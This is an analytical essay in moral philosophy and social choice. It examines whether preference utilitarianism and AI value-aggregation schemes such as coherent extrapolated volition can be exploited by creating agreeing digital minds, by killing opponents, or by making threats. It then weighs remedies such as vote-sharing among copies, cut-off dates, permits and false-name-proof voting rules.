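# Can an ethics that counts every mind's preferences be exploited? Created minds, threats and coalitions

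## What does it mean to count every mind's preferences?

Preference utilitarianism is the view that the best choice is the one that does most to satisfy the preferences of everyone it affects. It belongs to a family of views in ethics, economics and writing on artificial intelligence that judge a decision by some combination of what many minds want. A citizen who votes for whatever would please the most people most strongly applies such a view, as does a planning office that weighs residents' gains against their losses. A machine built to carry out the wishes of humankind would too. In this report, an aggregator is any person, institution or machine that chooses this way.

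Counting every mind's preferences, whatever the mind is like, seems fair. Critics say it is also easy to exploit, because those being counted can change their behavior to influence the result. Judging this objection requires knowing how the counting works.

The economist John Harsanyi set out the view in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1982). Nineteenth-century utilitarians had counted pleasure and pain, and the philosopher G. E. Moore had counted mental states of "intrinsic worth", such as the enjoyment of art or friendship. Harsanyi objected that people often want things other than states of their own minds. Someone who gives a friend a present, for example, mainly wants the friend to be pleased. Harsanyi instead proposed a principle of preference autonomy, which makes a person's own wants the final test of what is good for that person. But a person's manifest preferences,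 the ones that show in behaviour, may depend on false beliefs or careless reasoning. Harsanyi therefore held that only true preferences should count, meaning those the person would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a calm state of mind.

### Why utilities have no common scale

An aggregator needs numbers to combine preferences, and decision theorists get them from choices between gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives the example of someone who likes bananas best, coconuts least and strawberries somewhere in between. The banana gets a utility of 1 and the coconut 0. If this person is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, the strawberry has a utility of 0.7. Repeating this for every outcome yields a utility function. If the person's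 preferences meet a few consistency conditions, the person will always prefer the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

The endpoints 1 and 0 were arbitrary, though. If we give the banana 100 and the coconut 20 instead, the strawberry gets 76 and every choice stays the same. The numbers let us compare gaps between outcomes within one mind, but not a gap in one mind with a gap in another. *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, choosing between beer and vodka. Their utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that the difference between coffee and tea matters twice as much to Alice as the difference between beer and vodka does to Bob.

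People make such comparisons anyway. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), Harsanyi imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. This question is about differences in utility (how much each friend would gain) rather than levels (how well off each friend is overall), and a utilitarian needs to compare only differences. Harsanyi thought that philosophers and economists had exaggerated the difficulty of comparing ordinary pleasures and calamities, but admitted that comparison might be impossible for devotees of an esoteric kind of art. He proposed estimating another person's utility from psychological laws that hold for everybody, plus what one knows of that person's upbringing and temperament. This method presumably helps less with minds that do not share human psychology.

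### What Harsanyi's theorem proves

Even if the numbers are comparable, an aggregator could multiply them or look only at the worst-off mind instead of adding them up. The main argument for adding is Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955, which needs two assumptions. The first is that the individuals and the aggregator all rank gambles consistently, in the sense just described. The second is a Pareto condition, under which a gamble that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

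In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version of the proof, Ann and Bob each give a banana utility 1 and a coconut utility 0. Ann gives an apple utility $a$, and Bob gives a strawberry utility $s$. The aggregator scores whole outcomes, giving 1 if both get a banana and 0 if both get a coconut. Let $w$ be its score for a banana to Ann and a coconut to Bob, and $v$ its score for the reverse. What score $x$ should it give to an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob?

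Suppose Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut. Ann values the apple the same as a gamble that gives her a banana with probability $a$ and a coconut otherwise. Bob gets a coconut either way, so by the Pareto condition the aggregator must give the apple and the gamble the same score, $aw$. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob scores $sv$.

Now imagine two coins. If the gold coin lands heads, Ann gets the apple and Bob the strawberry; if it lands tails, both get coconuts. If the silver coin lands heads, Ann gets the apple and Bob a coconut; if it lands tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Whichever coin the aggregator tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob an even chance of a strawberry. Neither minds which coin it is, so the aggregator must be indifferent too:

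$$\tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}aw + \tfrac{1}{2}sv, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = aw + sv.$$

The score is a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's. Karni and Weymark (2024) state the general result for any number of individuals in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*: the aggregator's utility for a gamble $p$ must be $w_1v_1(p) + \dots + w_nv_n(p)$ plus a constant, where each $v_i$ is an individual's utility function and each $w_i$ is a positive weight. Some philosophers reject the step that uses the coins. Ann and Bob fare equally well however the gold coin lands, while the silver coin always leaves one of them with a coconut. Someone who cares about equality of outcome may think this difference matters even if neither Ann nor Bob does.

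Even if the proof holds, it does not fix the weights. Ann's and Bob's own preferences determine $a$ and $s$, but $w$ and $v$ come from the aggregator. Giving each of them a banana scores 1, so the weights must add up to 1, but any positive split is allowed. With $w = v = 0.5$, the aggregator is indifferent about who gets the only banana. With $w = 0.9$ and $v = 0.1$, it always gives the banana to Ann. Both aggregators satisfy every assumption of the theorem. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, acknowledged in a note that the postulates leave room for further considerations to influence the relative weights.

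We also can't treat the weights and the scales as separate problems. If we double all of Ann's utilities and halve her weight, every decision stays the same. Mononen reports in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that critics have called the weights in Harsanyi's theorem meaningless for this reason. In *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, Nebel (2022) defends Harsanyi's own reading, on which the theorem holds even if well-being can't be compared between people.

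The economist Amartya Sen also questioned what the numbers measure, since a utility function built from gambles reflects a person's attitude to risk and may not rise in step with how well the person's life goes. Harsanyi replied in the 1982 essay that willingness to take risks is decent evidence of how much someone cares. A person who risked death escaping a despotic government in order to attend a university has shown that the education matters a great deal to them. That seems right, but this evidence only compares the education with other things in the same person's life and doesn't show how to weigh that person's desire against a stranger's.

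### Normalisation

What fills the gap is normalisation, which means rescaling different minds' utility functions so that an aggregator can add them together. The simplest method gives every mind's best option a 1 and its worst a 0. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord describe a whole class of alternatives, each of which picks some statistical property of a utility function and makes it equal for everyone. They favour the variance, a measure of how widely a mind's utilities spread around their average, as the best way to give each party an equal say. (Their main concern is a person torn between rival moral theories, but they expect the arguments to carry over to rival people.)

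The choice of method can decide the outcome. Suppose there are three options, X, Y and Z. Ann wants X and is indifferent between Y and Z, so her utilities are 1, 0 and 0. Bob likes Y best, X least and Z halfway between, so his are 0, 1 and 0.5. On the zero-to-one scale, X and Y tie at 1 each. Equalising the variance stretches Bob's scale more than Ann's because his numbers are less spread out. The gap between X and Y becomes about 2.1 units for Ann and 2.4 for Bob, so Y wins.

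Karni and Weymark use the zero-to-one scale and say that adopting it is a normative judgement. It treats people as if they had equal capacities for well-being, even if they do not. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, doubt that any equal-say method based on preferences alone is adequate. Such a method might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a psychologically complex mind. It ignores the emotional signs people ordinarily use to judge how badly somebody wants something. It also gives the powerful no more weight than the powerless, so those with good alternatives may see no reason to cooperate. Weights based on bargaining power would fix this last problem, but they would come "perilously close" to the principle that might makes right.

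### Three choices that come before the count

Somebody has to settle more than the weights in advance. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the decisions into standing (whose views the aggregator includes), measurement (how it learns what those views are) and aggregation (how it combines them). A national election gives standing to eligible voters, measures their views by ballot, and aggregates them by a rule such as first-past-the-post. A market measures by purchases and gives more weight to the rich. Baum's example from AI is a driverless car that learns how to drive from its passengers. The passengers may prefer speed and everyone else less pollution, but only the passengers have standing. One study that Baum cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how engineers programmed such cars.

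Aggregating everyone's preferences cannot settle these choices without circularity, because someone must first decide who counts as everyone. A group can vote on who may vote, but only after someone has decided who takes part in that ballot. Women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them, and an electorate of both sexes might well have granted it sooner. Designers therefore cannot "let the AI figure it out", in Baum's phrase. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, argues that the same is true of manipulation, since any standard for telling fair from unfair ways of influencing the count will itself alter the result and so must also come from outside the count.

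The best-known proposal for building an aggregator is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, proposed that a very powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred will see that, in the sense that matters, he wants box B. So far, this resembles Harsanyi's true preferences, but Yudkowsky's extrapolation also includes people's wishes to be better than they are and the ways they would influence one another as they matured.

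The AI would then act where these extrapolated wishes cohere. Coherence depends on more than how many people share a wish. Yudkowsky allows that a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopedia-style entry, gives fairness as a leading motive, because people who build such a machine and have it serve only themselves or their friends wrong everybody else. In Baum's terms, CEV gives standing to every human now living, measures their preferences by extrapolation, and aggregates them by strength as well as number. In one version, the aggregation happens through bargaining in an imagined parliament.

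### The case for counting everyone

CEV counts every living human, including young children, cruel people and members of tribes who have never heard of AI. Unconditional inclusion goes further and counts every mind's preferences, regardless of what the mind wants, how it came to exist or how it behaves. Conditional inclusion counts a mind's preferences only if the mind meets some condition, such as cooperating with others.

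One argument for the unconditional policy is impartiality. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk formulate it as the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Harsanyi expressed a similar idea in a thought experiment where a sympathetic observer chooses between outcomes with an equal chance of taking anyone's place. An observer who might turn out to be a despised or newly made mind has a motive to want that mind counted. But impartiality does not justify the policy on its own, because the thought experiment requires first deciding whom "anyone" includes. Defenders of unconditional inclusion also have to claim that a mind's wants, origin and conduct are as irrelevant to its standing as its sex.

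There is some historical support for that addition, most plainly the exclusion of women from the vote. Baum also cites Michel Foucault's work on how much ideas of madness have changed over the centuries, which should worry anyone who would exclude the "antisocial" by today's definition. About a quarter of humanity is under 15 and has no vote, though Baum thinks this may do little harm where parents have standing. The later paper discusses deliberate abuse, such as voter suppression and genocides that left fewer living people with Indigenous values for an aggregator to count. A designer who may exclude people can give standing only to allies. Shulman and Bostrom warn that failing to respect the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humans.

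All this is good evidence that people in power draw the line around whose preferences count badly, and usually in their own favour, but it is weaker evidence that there should be no line. It was wrong to deny women the vote, for example, but it doesn't follow that we should count everything, including thermostats.

In a 1982 essay, Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum, even where they are a person's true preferences. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige anyone to help that person hurt a third. In his view, a malicious person stays in the moral community, "but not with his whole personality". This condition applies to particular preferences, whereas other conditions apply to the mind as a whole.

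### One hundred minds

A small example helps to state the objection to unconditional inclusion. One hundred minds must live with one of two plans, A or B. Sixty prefer A and forty prefer B. To set aside the hard questions, assume that all one hundred have standing, that the aggregator knows what each of them wants, and that normalisation has put them on one scale. Each mind has a stake of one unit on that scale, meaning that it gains one unit if its preferred plan goes ahead instead of the other. The total is 60 units for plan A and 40 for plan B, so the aggregator chooses A.

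The forty have lost a fair count. According to the objection, they can still win without changing the mind of a single one of the sixty:

- They can add minds. If they build or copy new minds that prefer B, the aggregator must count each newcomer like anyone else.
- They can have extreme or hostile preferences. A mind that wants B intensely enough, or that wants the other side to suffer, may carry far more than one unit into the sum.
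- They can make threats. If they declare that they will cause great suffering unless B goes ahead, an aggregator that cares about the victims' preferences has a reason to give way.

Someone can exploit the rule for whose preferences count by adding minds, and can use extreme preferences to exploit how preferences are measured and weighted. A threat could sway even an aggregator that handled all three well, because the threat changes what will happen if the aggregator chooses A.

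## Can a party win by creating minds that agree with it?

Suppose the forty minds that prefer plan B create 21 new ones that prefer it too. The count was 60 to 40 for plan A, and it is now 61 to 60 for plan B. None of the original hundred has changed sides, and the aggregator has added correctly. Under plan B, sixty of the original minds lose a unit each and forty gain one, so as a group they are 20 units worse off. The newcomers gain 21 units, which just outweighs that loss.

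Winning is worth 40 units to B's backers, so they gain if creating the 21 minds costs less than 40 units in total, or about 1.9 units each. The minds may not have to last long, because if the aggregator decides only once, their makers can stop paying for them as soon as it has chosen.

The newcomers have to be reliable. If each has a 10% chance of siding with A, it adds only 0.8 units to B's side of the balance on average, and the forty need about 26 minds rather than 21. If the newcomers are as likely to prefer A as B, making them achieves nothing. Children often grow up to disagree with their parents, so parents who hope to raise voters for their party have this problem, but makers of digital minds might avoid it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that copying an AI whose goals don't refer to the AI itself produces a population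 of agents with identical motives. If the original wants plan B to go ahead, every copy will too, whereas copies of an AI that wants money for itself will compete with it for the money.

### When both sides make minds

A's backers can respond by creating minds too. When they are behind 61 to 60, they need two more minds to retake the lead, and then B's backers need two more. At every step, the side that is behind compares the price of two minds with the value of the whole prize. It ignores what it has already spent, because it can't get that back.

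Economists have a standard model for this kind of race, which Gordon Tullock published in 1980 to describe people spending money to win a political favour. To apply it here, take two equal factions, each of which values the prize at $V$ units. Ignore the minds that already exist, and suppose for now that a faction's influence is proportional to the number of minds it makes. (The aggregator might draw lots weighted by support, for example, or split a budget in proportion.) A faction that spends $x$ on new minds while its rival spends $y$ can then expect a net gain of

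$$\frac{x}{x+y}V - x.$$

One more unit of spending raises the faction's expected winnings by $Vy/(x+y)^2$, so it should keep spending until this falls to 1. The factions are alike, so they spend the same amount. Setting $x = y$ gives $V/4x = 1$, so each spends a quarter of the prize and together they spend half.

If the prize is worth 40 units and a mind takes one unit to make, each faction makes ten. If both had made only five, a sixth mind would raise a faction's chance of winning from 50% to 54.5%, which is worth 1.8 units, more than the one unit it takes to make. At ten each, an eleventh mind would add only 2.4 percentage points, worth 0.95 units. The factions end up with even chances, as they would have if neither had made any minds, but each has used 10 units. Both would be better off agreeing to make none, but if only one side kept the agreement, the other could take the whole prize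 by making a single mind.

People in laboratories behave roughly as the model predicts. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) discusses an experiment by Millner and Pratt in which two players competed for 8 dollars under the proportional rule. On average, the pair spent 56% of the prize's value, slightly more than the predicted half.

The waste doesn't shrink as minds get cheaper. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, show that if the value of a share is proportional to its size, $n$ equal contestants together spend $(n-1)/n$ of the prize, whatever a unit of effort costs. Ten equal factions, for example, would spend 90% of it. Halving the price of a mind therefore doubles the number of minds and leaves total spending unchanged.

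Existing minds do limit the race at first. If each faction starts with forty members, each with one unit at stake, then by the same calculation neither gains by making new minds until each one takes less than a quarter of a unit to make. When each takes a hundredth of a unit, each faction makes 960 new minds, and the original forty make little difference.

An aggregator that adds up preferences is harsher than the proportional model, because it gives everything to the side with the larger total. Economists call this an all-pay auction, in which all the bidders forfeit their bids and the highest bidder gets the item (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996, *The all-pay auction with complete information*). Suppose again that we count only new minds, at one unit each, and that the prize is worth 40. No number of new minds is now stable. If one side makes ten, the other will make eleven, and so on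 up to forty, where the side that is behind would rather make none. But then its rival has no reason to make more than one.

In the only equilibrium, each side chooses an amount between 0 and 40 at random, with every amount equally likely. Against such a rival, making 30 minds uses 30 units and wins three times out of four, for an average return of 30 units. Making 10 uses 10 units and wins one time in four, for an average return of 10. Each side spends 20 units on average, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth, and neither can expect a net gain. According to *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests*, combined spending in a two-sided contest of this kind exceeds the value of the prize exactly half the time.

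These figures may be too pessimistic. Real lobbyists often spend very little compared with what they stand to win, which is a long-standing puzzle. One explanation Dickson and colleagues offer is that each additional part of a large prize is worth less to the winner than the one before, so contestants spend proportionally less on large prizes than on small ones. The models also treat all spending as lost, which is reasonable for a lobbyist's fees, but here the money pays for minds that might enjoy their lives.

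### Why digital minds make it practical

Among humans, the scheme is slow and expensive. A baby takes nine months to produce and many years to form a view on plans A and B. But anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, as Shulman and Bostrom explain. As long as new hardware earns enough to pay for its own manufacture, the number of digital minds could grow exponentially until something else limits it. Population changes that would take humans several centuries could then happen within a fraction of one lifetime.

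*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* also predicts that digital minds will be cheap to keep. They don't need physical housing or transport, they don't fall ill, and the hardware that runs them will probably keep getting cheaper. In one hypothetical case, the energy that sustains a human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique written for Arb Research, argues that the paper gives hardly any evidence for these low living costs. That criticism seems fair, because the exploit depends on the price of a mind, and the price of one as complex as a human's is still a guess.

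If the guess is right, institutions that treat everyone equally could soon be in trouble. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a universal basic income, paid out of taxes to offset the unemployment that AI causes. Suppose a fund just covers the living costs of a hundred humans, and one human costs as much to support as 120 digital minds, as in the energy example. If 900 digital minds appear with an equal claim, an equal stipend gives each human a tenth of what they need and each digital mind twelve times what it needs. Anyone who made the 900 and collected their surplus would profit greatly. Spending the money where it buys the most life would be even worse for the humans, since a day of human life costs as much as four months of digital life.

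The critique for Arb Research replies that fairness doesn't require equal stipends. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this discriminates against those who are not disabled, so a state could pay humans more because they need more. With 900 digital minds this works quite well, because the fund falls only about 7% short of what everybody needs. With 12,000, the fund covers half of what everybody needs, and nothing in the reply would stop the number of digital minds from rising further.

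Elections have the same weakness. Under one person, one vote, a large enough population of digital minds would control the government, and with it taxes and property law. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can create large numbers of reliable supporters for any cause, a society must either give up the simple rule of one person, one vote or control the creation of such minds. The law professor Ryan Calo had already described the dilemma as a conflict of rights in *Robot rights rule* (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2015). He imagines a sentient machine that claims both the right to copy itself and the right to take part in democracy, and asks which right we should take away.

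If created minds can vote, are cheap to make and reliably agree with their makers, I think a society has to choose between the right to create minds and the right to an equal vote. Humans can have both rights only because they reproduce slowly and their children think for themselves. But the choice may be less stark than it sounds, since a society could limit either right without abolishing it, for instance by making copies share a vote or by setting quotas on new minds.

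### How remote is the case?

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. Eighteen did research on digital minds, 18 worked in AI research or policy, 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics, and seven were professional forecasters. The other four reported no specific expertise. Participants gave numerical forecasts and explained their reasoning. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare.

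The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. The median forecasts for when were:

| By the end of the period to | Median probability that a digital mind exists |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Participants then had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to forecast how fast the population would grow. The median forecast was that digital minds would match the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years, and of a trillion within ten. Some participants expected much slower growth, so the mean for a billion was 89 years, even without those who answered "never".

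The exploit also requires somebody to give these minds standing. The median participant gave a 70% chance that, ten years after the first digital mind, at least 10,000 digital minds would be consistently demanding civil rights such as legal personhood or the vote. But the median forecast was that only 30% of citizens would support civil rights for digital minds.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important, and most participants had some connection to communities that take the idea seriously. The seven professional forecasters gave a median of 15% for 2040, against about 50% among both the digital-minds researchers and the AI experts. But Caviola and Saad also cite a separate survey of 582 AI researchers whose median forecast for AI with subjective experience was 25% by 2034, close to their own result. The case is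 therefore speculative, but likely enough to matter to someone designing a long-lived aggregator. It may also arise sooner if the aggregator counts preferences whether or not the minds that hold them have any experience.

### Births and deaths

Governments have already tried to change who gets counted by influencing human births. Israel has long had a fertility policy aimed partly at maintaining a Jewish majority, and many countries have used forced sterilisation to hold down the numbers of some groups. Baum lists policies on human births alongside the mass production of AI subjects, which could be as simple as pasting software onto new hardware. Digital copying might take an afternoon, while birth policies take a generation to work.

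A faction can also win by killing its opponents. If B's backers kill 21 of the sixty, they win by 40 to 39, so this scheme needs as many deaths as the other needed births. In one of Baum's examples, a country puts its resources into AI research while a rival puts its own into weapons. The first country builds a very powerful AI and, for ethical reasons, has it follow the values of every living human. The rival then kills everyone in the first country, and the AI adopts the values of the survivors.

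Baum thinks states would rarely kill on this scale just to influence an aggregator, but that control over an extremely powerful AI might tempt them. They could also miscalculate. For example, governments planned for nuclear war for decades before scientists discovered nuclear winter, which would harm the attacker too.

The rule "count everyone alive" doesn't forbid the killing, because the dead no longer count. The attack works because preferences are counted only afterwards. If they had been counted beforehand to decide whether to allow the killing, the victims' wish to live would have weighed heavily against it.

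### Whether the new minds matter and whether their maker should gain

It is harder to say what is wrong with creating 21 minds that are glad to exist than what is wrong with murder, which has obvious victims. Discussions of this often confuse the question of whether the new minds' interests matter with the question of whether their creators should gain influence by making them.

We can protect created minds without giving them equal political power. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functions and the same conscious experience, and differ only in how they came into existence. On this principle, torturing one of the 21 would be just as wrong as torturing one of the original hundred. But Bostrom and Shulman add that equal status need not mean equal treatment in every respect, and that a state might limit the political power of copies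 made illegally in bulk. States already protect young children without letting them vote.

Separating protection from influence is much harder for a pure preference aggregator than for a state. A state can protect a mind through criminal law and decide separately whether to give it a vote. The aggregator does both by adding the mind's preferences to the sum. If the created minds want plan B, then on a preference view plan B is good for them, and ignoring that preference means ignoring part of their good. Keeping their maker from gaining would require a reason to discount that preference while still counting, say, their wish not to suffer.

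Population ethics, which studies choices that affect who will exist, might seem to supply one. On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains more total well-being. The average view instead compares well-being per mind. Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that what matters is how an act affects people who exist or will exist anyway. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people".

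We can compare these views by giving each mind a score of 1 if its preferred plan goes ahead and 0 otherwise. We assume that making minds takes no resources and that a score of 0 means a life is neither good nor bad for the mind living it.

| What happens | Total | Average | Original hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new minds, plan A | 60 | 0.600 | 60 |
| 21 new minds that prefer B, plan B | 61 | 0.504 | 40 |
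| 21 new minds that prefer B, plan A | 60 | 0.496 | 60 |
| 21 new minds that prefer A, plan A | 81 | 0.669 | 60 |

On the total view, making the 21 and choosing B is slightly better than making nobody. But making 21 minds that prefer A would be better by another 20 units, and the sixty would get the plan they wanted. The total view therefore gives us a reason to make satisfied minds, but no reason to favour the ones B's backers would make. It also relies on the assumption about zero, which doesn't follow from utilities built from gambles. If merely being alive were worth another half a unit, making minds of either kind would look even better.

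On the average view, the scheme makes things worse, since the average falls from 0.600 to 0.504. But if B's backers create 51 new minds instead of 21, plan B satisfies 91 minds out of 151, and the average rises to 0.603, so the objection no longer applies. When minds are easy to create, the average view therefore counts against a narrow win but not a large one.

A person-affecting view gives the clearest reason not to create the 21 newcomers. The original hundred lose 20 units overall, and the newcomers' satisfaction can't make up for that loss, because nobody would have missed out if the newcomers had never existed. Some versions also give a strong reason not to create miserable lives, though B's backers could avoid this objection by creating contented supporters.

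Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict person-affecting view implies we have no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. The critique for Arb Research replies that they conflate two claims: that making happy people is neutral, and that an act is good only if it makes some particular person better off. Someone can hold the first without the second, and the climate example counts only against the second. I think the reply succeeds, so the person-affecting case against making the 21 can survive the climate objection.

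Unfortunately, a person-affecting view only helps before the minds exist. Shulman and Bostrom note that the complications from person-affecting principles disappear afterwards, because the newcomers are then existing people like everyone else. With 121 minds in the world, plan B beats plan A by 61 to 60 on the total view and by 0.504 to 0.496 on the average view, and a person-affecting view that counts everyone now alive agrees. An aggregator could hold that making the 21 was wrong and still have to choose B. As long as it considers only the options currently available, B's backers can win by making the minds first and asking it to choose later.

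## Can rules about copies and new minds stop this?

Once the 21 newcomers exist, an aggregator that counts every mind will choose plan B. A rule adopted beforehand might prevent this by giving newcomers less weight or making them harder to create.

### Sharing a vote among copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if humans could duplicate themselves exactly, the law might make them share their voting power with their duplicates. Suppose 21 of plan B's 40 backers each make one copy under such a rule. Those 21 backers and their copies would each have half a unit of weight, so B's side would still have 40 units and the aggregator would still choose A. The result would be the same if they each made a thousand copies.

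Treating copies as a group has a precedent in law, which holds people responsible for what they did decades ago, even if they have changed a lot since. Copies may resemble one another more closely than people resemble their younger selves, so Bostrom and Shulman think copies might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively. But they also believe that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. If so, a pure preference aggregator that splits one unit of weight among copies would neglect real suffering. If a mind had 99 copies, its wish not to be tortured would get a hundredth of the weight it would get if the mind had none.

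The rule also needs a test for what counts as a copy. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an almost exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. B's backers could change a copy's memories and tastes but keep its support for plan B, or design a new mind from scratch that wants B. In *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong discussion of democracy among copied minds, one commenter thought that requiring copies to differ by some percentage would be too easy to game. Testing only for agreement about B would count every newcomer as a copy, but it would also merge the forty original backers into a single voter.

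Another commenter proposed splitting the creator's vote with every new mind, "electronic or flesh". The total would then stay constant and nobody would have to identify copies. But parents would lose part of their vote when they had a child, and anybody could transfer weight to the other side by creating minds that support it. If B's backers paid 11 of the sixty to create 99 supporters of B each, those 11 would each keep a hundredth of a vote, and B would win by 50.89 to 49.11. This amounts to buying votes, and a secret ballot would not prevent it, because the buyers could inspect the new minds before paying.

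### Cut-off dates and waiting periods

An aggregator could instead count only the minds that existed on a fixed date. This rule treats copies, near-copies and newly designed minds alike. If the date is before the 21 were created, plan A wins by 60 to 40. If the aggregator also records everyone's preferences on that date and keeps counting the preferences of those who die, B's backers gain nothing by killing their opponents.

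With a cut-off date, later changes of mind don't count, and neither does a child born the next day. This may be tolerable for a single decision, but a long-lived aggregator would end up following the recorded wishes of the dead. A cut-off also preserves the effects of earlier violence. Baum argues that aggregating preferences without making allowance for past genocides in effect amounts to accepting that might makes right.

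If lawmakers announce the cutoff date a month ahead, both sides have a month to make as many minds as they can. A date in the past would avoid the rush, but it would also exclude minds that people had made since for innocent reasons.

A waiting period is milder. Many countries make children wait 18 years for the vote, and a commenter in *Ideas wanted* pointed out that even a moderate delay would stop people from multiplying just before an election and merging again afterwards. B's backers may also have to support newcomers during the wait, and they gain only if they spend less than about 1.9 units on each one. If running a mind takes 0.1 units a year, they would spend 1.8 units over an 18-year wait and barely gain, while a 20-year wait would leave them with a loss. But backers would spend nothing on newcomers who supported themselves while they waited, and the newcomers' makers could design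 them not to change their minds in the meantime.

### Bonds, permits and penalties

Shulman and Bostrom also mention requiring prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs. This would protect the offspring and the welfare budget, but it might not stop people from creating minds to sway the count of preferences. Suppose the bond is ten units per mind, and the makers get it back once the newcomer can support itself. Bonds for 21 newcomers total 210 units. If the makers could otherwise have earned 5% a year on that money, the bonds cost them 10.5 units in the first year, while winning is worth 40.

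A non-refundable fee of two units would deter them, but a closer contest would need a higher fee. If 51 minds preferred A and 49 preferred B, three new minds that preferred B would tip the result, and B's supporters would gain by creating them if each cost less than about 16 units. In an evenly divided society of a million, a single new mind could decide an outcome worth half a million units to one side. A fee high enough to prevent that would end almost all reproduction, while a lower one would let the rich buy influence.

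Permits limit the number of newcomers directly. If each of the hundred may make one new mind that shares its view, and all of them do, A wins by 120 to 80. But if A's sixty supporters don't want offspring, B's forty win by 80 to 60 without breaking any rule. If people can trade permits, B's supporters need to buy only 21 from the other side to win by 101 to 99. The permit office could require newcomers to mirror the existing population, with sixty supporters of A for every forty of B. In *Ideas wanted*, a commenter responded to a similar idea by objecting that a government that decides how offspring must differ from their parents might as well set the policy itself.

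Enforcing permits also requires knowing what is running on private computers. Bostrom and Shulman accept this and describe a digital inspector that would have full access, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories. They add that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. Someone could evade the rule with a single data centre that the inspectors missed.

If a state limits the political power of illegal copies, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest, it has to give them no power at all for the limit to be reliable. If illegal newcomers had half the normal weight, B's backers would need 41 of them. At a tenth of the normal weight they would need 201, which may still be cheap to make. Giving the newcomers no weight would remove the incentive to create them, but it would punish them for something their makers did. *Ideas wanted* warns that licensing could lead to a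 huge disenfranchised majority or a brutally repressed illegal underworld.

Punishing the makers is fairer, but it may not deter people willing to sacrifice themselves for a cause. For such groups, Bostrom and Shulman consider sanctions against the group's goals. For example, the aggregator could deduct a unit from plan B for every illegal newcomer that supports it. But then A's backers could secretly make supporters of B and let the inspectors find them.

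### One voter under many names

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in online polls, where one person can vote under many names. Conitzer and Yokoo's *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (2010) gives the example of a global election for new Seven Wonders of the World, in which anybody with several email addresses could vote several times. They call a voting rule false-name-proof if nobody ever gains by using more than one identity. Majority rule fails because one supporter of A can defeat two supporters of B by voting under three names.

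In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2008) proved that only one kind of voting rule is false-name-proof and also meets two other conditions. The first is voluntary participation, meaning that nobody does worse by voting than by staying at home. The second is neutrality, meaning that the rule treats all the options alike. With some fixed probability, a rule of this kind picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random, chooses one if every voter prefers it to the other, and tosses a coin if they disagree. With two plans, the best of these rules chooses whichever plan everyone prefers and otherwise tosses a coin, even if voters split 99 to 1.

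A short argument by Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, helps to explain why. They present it for rules that don't use chance, but with two options it also works for rules that do. Suppose Ann has voted for A, and then somebody with the same preferences votes too. The extra vote can't raise A's chances, because then Ann could have gained by casting it herself under a false name. It can't lower them either, because then the second voter would have done better not to vote. Since the extra vote changes nothing, duplicates can be removed one at a time until 60 votes against 40 become one against one. A rule that treats both plans and all voters alike then has to give each plan an equal chance.

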